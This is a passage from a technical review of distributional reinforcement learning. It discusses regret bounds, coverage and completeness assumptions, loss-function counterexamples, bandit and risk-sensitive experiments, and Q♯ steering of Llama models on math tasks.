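The second-order bounds for these algorithms contain different variances. The bounds for DistUCB and O-DISCO use the variance of the actions or policies that the algorithm played, so a predictable best policy does not guarantee fast learning if the agent also tries unpredictable ones. The bound for P-DISCO uses the variance of the policy its output is compared with. The proof can transfer the estimation error from the data to this policy as long as the data cover what the policy does.

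The coefficient C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain that state and action together. If the policy takes an action in some state half the time, and that case makes up only 0.5 per cent of the data, C is at least 100. For a single step and ignoring constants, P-DISCO's shortfall after N samples is at most √(C·V/N) + C/N, where V is the comparison policy's average cost or, in the second-order bound, its variance. With C = 100 and N = 10,000, the first term is 0.1 if V is 1 but 0.01 if V is 0.01. The second term is 0.01 in both cases. Poor coverage therefore raises the bound much less when the comparison policy has low average cost or low variance, though it still raises it. If the data contain no example of something the policy does, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

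### What the theorems require

The theorems for O-DISCO and P-DISCO assume distributional Bellman completeness. Both algorithms build their targets by adding the observed cost to a draw from the model's predicted distribution at the next step. Completeness means that the distribution of this sum always belongs to the model class. If it doesn't, the fit can converge to a wrong answer.

The corresponding assumption for means is weaker. Suppose the class contains every distribution on the two values 0 and 0.5, and the current step always costs 0.1. The target then takes the values 0.1 and 0.6, so no distribution in the class fits it, but a number between 0 and 1 can still represent its mean. Adding models may not help, because each new model creates new targets. In the small-loss paper, Wang and colleagues suggest using a second, larger class to fit the targets. They also prove that the distributional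 assumption holds in low-rank MDPs, where a few hidden features determine the transition probabilities, if costs lie on a fixed grid. The second-order paper takes the practical success of distributional methods as a sign that the assumption is usually realistic. This is weak evidence, because the methods could succeed for other reasons, such as learning better network representations, an explanation proposed by Lyle and colleagues.

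Computation is a harder obstacle, though not for bandits, where DistCB and DistUCB are both practical. In MDPs, searching the set of plausible models for the most optimistic or pessimistic one is NP-hard, even when the states fit in a small table. Wang and colleagues note that replacing this search with occasional random actions makes O-DISCO close to C51. But the proof relies on the search, so the theorem does not apply to C51, and random actions suffice only where exploration is easy.

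In the loss-function paper, Wang and colleagues give a way to avoid the search. If the agent can explore and also has at least as many stored samples as it collects, with good coverage, then fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm, achieves small-loss and second-order bounds without optimism or pessimism. The drawback is that the resulting bound is the sum of the online and offline bounds, including the coverage coefficient.

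The constants are also large. The small-loss bound for O-DISCO is

160H·√(K·V*·d·ln K·β) + 18,000H²·d·ln K·β,

where H is the horizon, d the eluder dimension and β the logarithm of HK times the number of models, divided by the permitted probability of failure. In the most favourable case, V* is 0, H and d are 1, and β is just ln K. Even then the bound is larger than K until about 4.2 million episodes. No agent can have a regret above K, because costs lie between 0 and 1, so up to that point the bound adds no information. With 1,000 models and a failure probability of 5 per cent, this takes more than 7 million episodes. The constants reflect the convenience of the proof and not how the algorithm behaves, but they mean that the theorem cannot explain an improvement seen after a few thousand episodes. It can only suggest a mechanism.

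### Whether squared loss is really worse

A better upper bound for one method does not prove that another method is worse, since the other may just lack a good proof. Foster and Krishnamurthy showed that the difference is real with a counterexample that holds for more than 100 million samples. Wang and colleagues simplified it in the loss-function paper so that it holds for more than 400 samples. In this counterexample, the learner sees the costs of both actions in every sample, fits a model of the mean costs and then plays the action with the lower predicted cost.

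In the example with n = 10,000, one context is rare, with probability 1/10,000. In the common context, the first action costs 1 with probability 0.0000125 and otherwise nothing, and the second always costs 0.00125. In the rare context, the first action costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always costs 0.5. The learner chooses between a correct model and one that is wrong only about the first action, giving it a mean cost of 0.0025 in the common context and 0 in the rare one.

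With a probability of at least 10 per cent, the rare context appears exactly once in the sample, the first action costs 0 there, and it costs almost nothing in the common context. If all its sampled costs are 0, the correct model has a total squared error of 0.25, nearly all from the one rare case, while the wrong model's total over the 9,999 common cases is only 0.06. Minimising squared loss therefore selects the wrong model, and the learner plays the second action in the common context. Its average cost is then 0.0013, about 20 times the lowest achievable. With cross-entropy loss, the totals are about 0.8 for the correct model and 25 for the wrong one, so the learner selects the correct model.

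The best cost in this example is at most 1/n, but the learner's shortfall is at least 1/(32√n) with a probability of at least 10 per cent. Squared loss used this directly therefore cannot achieve a small-loss bound, though the example does not rule out cleverer uses of it.

### The loss or the distribution

The counterexample also suggests that the benefit may come from the loss function rather than from learning the distribution, because a model trained with cross-entropy loss avoids the error while predicting only the mean. For a prediction p and a cost y, this loss is −y·ln p − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p). It treats a cost of 0.3 like a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.3, and the prediction that minimises the average loss is the true mean. Applying the triangular discrimination inequality to these coin distributions gives a small-loss bound without modelling the real cost distribution.

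FastCB differs from DistCB only in fitting means with cross-entropy, and Foster and Krishnamurthy prove that its expected regret has the same small-loss rate. Its bound also has smaller constants. With two actions, 1,000 models and a best cost of zero, the bound is about 8,300 for FastCB and about 46,000 for DistCB at a failure probability of 5 per cent. However, DistCB's bound covers the regret of a single run, not just the expected regret.

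In the loss-function paper, Wang and colleagues extend the cross-entropy result to MDPs, both online and with fixed data, assuming only the ordinary completeness condition for means. For low-rank MDPs, learning distributions weakens the small-loss guarantee. If the MDP has d features and costs lie on a grid of M values, the complexity of the distribution class contains a term d·M, while the class of means has only d. With the 51 values used in C51, this can make the leading term about seven times larger. The benefit proved for distributions in the 2023 paper thus comes from the logarithmic loss, which MLE and cross-entropy share.

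Second-order bounds, which depend on variance, give a stronger reason to learn the whole distribution. Among costs between 0 and 1 with a given mean, the variance is largest when the cost is always either 0 or 1. Cross-entropy treats every cost this way, so it cannot take advantage of costs that vary less.

The loss-function paper includes a new theorem meant to prove this, but its example does not separate cross-entropy from MLE. One action always costs 1/2, and the other costs 1 with a probability slightly above 1/2 and otherwise 0. With a probability of at least 1/4, minimizing cross-entropy selects a wrong model that predicts an average cost of 1/2 for both actions (strictly, slightly less for the random action, to break the tie). Wang and colleagues write that the example does not apply to MLE. But the random action's cost is always 0 or 1, and for such costs MLE and cross-entropy are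 the same loss. If the learner chooses between the two corresponding distributions, MLE selects the wrong one equally often. This does not contradict the second-order bound for a learner that simply acts on the MLE fit, because that bound includes the variance of the learned policy's cost, which is about 1/4 here.

A variant of the squared-loss example does separate cross-entropy from MLE. Let the first action in the common context always cost 0.5 and the second always 0.50125, and let the wrong model predict 0.5025 for the first. The rare context stays as before. When it turns up once with a cost of 0, the wrong model's cross-entropy over the common cases is only 0.125 above the minimum, while the correct model loses 0.69 on the rare case, so minimizing cross-entropy selects the wrong model. Under MLE, a wrong distribution with a mean of 0.5025 must fit 9,999 costs of exactly 0.5. If it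 puts a probability of 0.995 on 0.5 and the rest on 1, its log-likelihood is about 50 lower than the correct model's, and MLE rejects it.

Even so, a learner can adapt to variance without modelling distributions. *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (Pacchiano, 2024) proves a second-order bound that assumes only that the model class contains the true means. Its method groups observations by how uncertain the learner still is about them and fits each group by least squares. The obstacle is therefore the direct use of squared loss in a single fit, not squared loss itself.

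Jia and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?*, independently reached a similar bound. They also proved that, for some model classes, regret must be at least on the order of the smaller of the eluder dimension and √(AK), even if the costs have no variance. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, √(AK) is about 316. The table's purely logarithmic regret for problems without randomness therefore requires a model class with a small eluder dimension.

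*Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss* (Li and Jun, 2025) goes further and obtains a second-order bound for plain regression by changing only the loss. If a model's means are correct, its errors average to zero and nobody can make money by betting on their direction. If another model is closer to the truth, a gambler who bets on its predictions will profit. Li and Jun's method chooses the model against which the best such gambler wins least. They call adapting to variance "a free lunch, statistically speaking", because the method needs no model of the variance or the distribution. It does need extra computation, since the learner must search over all rival models and bet sizes for each candidate. The theorem covers regression on independent samples, without exploration.

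These three results concern one-step problems. For MDPs, most earlier second-order bounds rely on weighting each observation by its variance, which Wang and colleagues describe as hard to extend beyond linear models. The theoretical case for learning distributions is therefore strongest in problems with several steps, nonlinear models, and costs that are predictable but not small.

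## Experiments with bandits, a small test problem and language models

Wang and his co-authors tested their one-step algorithms, DistCB and DistUCB, with ordinary neural networks because O-DISCO and P-DISCO require a search that is too slow to run.

### House prices, insurance risks and images

Both algorithms faced the same three contextual-bandit tasks, which come from public datasets.

- House prices: the learner sees a house's features and names one of 100 prices between 0.01 and 1. If the named price is above the true one, the cost is 1. Otherwise it is 1 minus the named price.
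- Insurance risk: the learner sees a customer's details and picks one of eight risk levels. Too high a level costs 1, and too low a level costs 0.1 for each level of difference.
- CIFAR-100 images: the learner picks one of 100 classes, which fall into 20 broader groups. The right class costs 0, a wrong class in the right group costs 0.5, and anything else costs 1.

The image task fits the theory best because the right class always costs 0 and the cost of each choice is not random. In the housing task, even a perfect guess costs 1 minus the price, so any guess for a house priced at 0.3 costs at least 0.7. The lowest achievable cost is close to zero only if most houses are near the top of the price range.

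In the small-loss paper, Wang and colleagues compared DistCB with two algorithms that predict only the mean cost, SquareCB with squared loss and FastCB with cross-entropy. Across 10 random seeds, DistCB had the lowest average cost on all three tasks, both over the whole run and over the last 100 episodes. On house prices, it averaged 0.726 over the run and 0.708 over the last 100 episodes, with standard errors of 0.0003 and 0.0019. These results don't show that the tasks were close to solved. On the images, SquareCB still had an average cost of 0.828 over the last 100 episodes, compared with an expected 0.97 for picking classes at random.

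DistCB's win over FastCB is the most informative result. Both algorithms explore by the same rule and use a logarithmic loss, so the remaining difference is that DistCB fits a whole distribution. Wang and colleagues remark that existing theory cannot fully explain this win, since the two algorithms have small-loss bounds of the same form. The bounds are also far too loose for experiments of this size. With 100 actions, 1,000 models and a failure probability of 5 per cent, DistCB's bound is about 2.3 million even if the best cost is zero, while misclassifying all 60,000 CIFAR-100 images would cost at most 60,000.

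DistCB may benefit from adapting to variance, but the second-order bound applies to DistUCB, and Wang and colleagues left open whether exploration rules like DistCB's can achieve such a bound. The extra outputs may also help the network learn better features, as Lyle and colleagues suggested for C51. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the second-order paper, Wang and colleagues compared DistUCB with RegCB, an optimistic algorithm that uses squared loss. The table gives average costs over three seeds, with standard errors in brackets.

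| Task | RegCB, whole run | DistUCB, whole run | RegCB, last 100 | DistUCB, last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.708 (0.051) | 0.683 (0.057) | 0.676 (0.038) | 0.640 (0.037) |
| Insurance risk | 0.287 (0.058) | 0.248 (0.061) | 0.278 (0.055) | 0.236 (0.054) |
| Images | 0.890 (0.053) | 0.862 (0.058) | 0.854 (0.053) | 0.823 (0.060) |

Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the stronger theory leads to better algorithms. The evidence for that is weak, because every gap is smaller than one standard error. DistUCB did better on all three tasks, but it would do so one time in eight even if the two algorithms were equally good. The differences within each seed might vary less than the standard errors suggest, but the paper does not report them.

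The experiment also uses a different version of DistUCB from the one in the theorem. The theorem's version searches through all plausible models, while the experiment's version trains a copy of the network to match the original's predictions on old cases and differ from them on new ones. It then reduces the predicted cost by a bonus based on squared differences between predicted means. RegCB uses the same kind of bonus. The likelihood test behind the second-order proof is therefore not used for exploration, and the experiment mainly compares two ways of fitting a network.

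The exploration method may matter more than the loss. RegCB and SquareCB both use squared loss, but on the insurance task RegCB averaged 0.287, while SquareCB averaged 0.456 in the earlier paper. That gap is more than four times the gap between RegCB and DistUCB, although run lengths and tuning may differ between the papers.

### Policies for the worst outcomes

For the tail-risk experiments, Wang and colleagues used the two-step problem in which the best policy gambles only after a first reward of 0. They ran the optimistic method with UCBVI and the policy-gradient method with natural policy gradient, which is related to PPO. The table shows averages over 10 runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

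| Risk measure | Optimistic | Policy gradient | Best Markovian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | 1.07 ± 0.01 | 1.06 ± 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Entropic risk, parameter −1 | 1.25 ± 0.01 | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.25 |
| Entropic risk, parameter −2 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.91 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.25 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.5 |
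| CVaR, τ = 0.5 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.0 |

The optimistic method reaches the best possible value in every row, up to sampling error. Memory does not help under entropic risk, because the exponential utility turns the sum of rewards into a product. The first reward therefore multiplies the value of both options by the same factor and cannot change which is better.

Wang and colleagues also trained neural-network policies for CVaR at τ = 0.25, with two versions of PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. All three stalled near the Markovian value of 0.5 after about 2,000 steps and reached 0.75 only after about 8,000. They suggest that Markovian policies are local optima that are easier to learn. Stopping training at the plateau would leave a policy that ignores the first reward. Since this happens even in a problem with a single choice between two options, it could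 be a serious difficulty in larger problems, which these simulations do not cover.

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, tested static risk on larger problems from finance, healthcare and robotics. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of the return that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR is a special case. Their method alternates between using the current distribution of returns to fix a utility function and training a policy to maximise the average utility. The policy's inputs include the reward collected so far and the accumulated discount factor, which together serve the same purpose as the budget.

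In Moghimi and Ku's trading task, the agent buys and sells an asset whose price tends to return to a long-run average. It pays transaction costs and a penalty for anything it still holds at the end. Moghimi and Ku trained agents for static CVaR at τ = 0.2 and evaluated them on 10,000 simulated episodes with each of five seeds. They compared these agents with the common method of picking, at every step, the action with the best CVaR of the remaining return. Both approaches did about equally well in the worst fifth of episodes, but one of the static agents, TD3-CVaR, had a higher average return.

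The two agents also differed in their underlying algorithms, so Moghimi and Ku made a second comparison that changed only the treatment of risk, using a spectral measure with exponential weights. As before, applying the measure at every step gave more cautious policies with lower average returns. This is evidence against the common method, but not against iterated risk as an objective, because Lim and Malik showed that the common method may optimise neither kind of risk.

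### Steering a language model with Q♯

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the MDP for this process, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic, because each token is added to the text. In a mathematics task, the reward comes at the end and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

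Developers usually train on such rewards by changing the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues instead leave the original model, called the reference model, unchanged and train a small second model to steer it. They maximise the average reward minus η times the KL divergence, which measures how far the steered model's probabilities move from the reference model's. This penalty makes the steered model less likely to exploit flaws in the reward or lose earlier skills.

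This objective has an exact solution. The best steered model gives each complete answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(R/η), where R is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Summing over all possible continuations gives the rule for a single token:

probability of token y after text x ∝ (reference probability of y after x) × E[exp(R/η)].

The expected value assumes that the reference model writes the rest of the answer after y. To steer optimally, it is therefore enough to know the distribution of the reference model's final reward. Q♯ learns it in repeated rounds:

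1. The steered model writes an answer up to a random point, and the reference model finishes it.
2. A comparison with the known solution gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The small model learns to predict the reward from every partial text after the switch, using the data from all rounds so far.

In the first round, the reference model generates every answer in full, with 16 answers per question. Zhou and colleagues saw no major improvement after the second round. During steering, the small model evaluates only the 20 tokens that are most probable under the reference model, which limits the extra computation.

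The small model trains only on rewards that the reference model received. It does not bootstrap, which would mean training on its own predictions for the next step, so Q♯ does not need distributional Bellman completeness. Also unlike C51, Q♯ uses more than the mean of the learned distribution. The quantity η·ln E[exp(R/η)] is an entropic risk with the sign of its parameter reversed, so it favours tokens that offer even a small chance of a high reward. This is sensible because the steered model can then select later tokens that make that reward more likely.

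Controlled decoding (CD), an earlier method by Mudgal and co-authors, uses only the average reward, because it replaces E[exp(R/η)] with exp(E[R]/η). Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a choice between two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the reference model picks a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.05. If the reference model is equally likely to take either branch and η is 0.1, CD goes left 62 per cent of the time. The optimal model goes right more than 99 per cent of the time and then almost always picks the reward of 1.

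CD can also move too far from the reference model when the choice of token makes little difference. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. At η = 0.1 the optimal rule multiplies the odds of the first token against the second by about 1.1, but CD multiplies them by 2.7.

For Q♯, Zhou and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over K rounds grows at most like √K, and only logarithmically if the reference model's reward has no variance. Besides deterministic transitions, the main assumption is that the model class contains the true reward distributions. But the bound is very large for a language model, because it grows in proportion to the number of possible tokens, about 128,000 for Llama 3. Another factor reaches about 22,000 at η = 0.1 if a partial answer can contain a mistake from which the reference model never recovers. The simplified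 bound for right-or-wrong rewards is infinite in that case. The version of Q♯ in the theorem also plays a random token at the switching point, unlike the practical version.

### Results on mathematics and path-finding

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The reference models were Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the steering model was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Meta released all three models in 2024. They are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores.

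| Task and reference model | Accuracy: reference | Accuracy: CD | Accuracy: Q♯ | KL: CD | KL: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ scores higher than CD in every row, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The MATH test has 500 problems, which alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, although using the same problems for both methods makes the comparison more precise. The difference in KL divergence from the reference model is much clearer, with CD's two to three times as large as Q♯'s. On held-out GSM8K problems, Zhou and colleagues also varied η and found that Q♯ was more accurate than CD at comparable divergences. When η was too small, CD did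 worse than the unsteered model.

Steering the much larger Llama 3.1 70B with the same small model raised its accuracy on MATH from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent. A steering model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 64.1 per cent. For Llama 3 70B, the gain was only about 1 point, and accuracy by majority vote over eight answers fell slightly.

Voting helps more than steering but takes more computation. The majority answer among eight unsteered attempts by the smaller Llama 3.1 was right on 57.0 per cent of the MATH problems, compared with 46.7 per cent for one steered attempt. Combining voting with steering gave 60.1 per cent.

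Zhou and colleagues also used a path-finding task from earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. A star graph has d paths leading out from a centre, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model the shortcut of picking a first node at random and following that path to its end, so it is right only one time in d on new graphs.

The authors trained GPT-2 models in this way and then tried to correct the shortcut. REINFORCE and RPO, which change the model's own parameters, reached an accuracy of at most one in d. DPO, which also changes them, made both correct and incorrect paths less probable, and its accuracy fell to zero in two of the three settings. Q♯ and CD were both almost always right. Once the first node is fixed, the reference model's success is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and in both cases the average reward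 leads to the same weights as the full distribution. The result therefore supports steering with a learned value, whether or not the method learns a distribution.

### The contribution of the distribution

CD differs from Q♯ in its steering formula, its loss and its use of a fixed dataset, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the distribution either. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed one part of Q♯ at a time and measured accuracy on problems held out from the training sets. After one round of training, replacing the distributional loss with squared loss lowered accuracy from 82.3 to 81.4 per cent on GSM8K with Llama 3, and from 67.4 to 65.4 per cent on MATH with Llama 3.1. Other choices had effects of similar size. Training on only one partial text per answer, instead of all those after the switch, lowered accuracy by 1.8 and 2.9 points, and a second round of training raised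 it by 1.2 and 1.1 points.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the distributional loss is cross-entropy. Cross-entropy and squared loss both train the small model to estimate the same number, the probability of success, so these tests compare the two losses without giving either model more information to learn. The gain of 1 or 2 points is consistent with the theoretical advantage of cross-entropy over squared loss, but it could have other causes.

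The distribution would matter much more with graded rewards, such as scores for the quality of a chat response. Suppose one token always leads to a score of 0.5 and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have the same mean, but at η = 0.1 the optimal rule gives the second token about 74 times the weight of the first. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of Q♯ that sorts such rewards into bins, much as C51 does, but all their experiments use right-or-wrong rewards.
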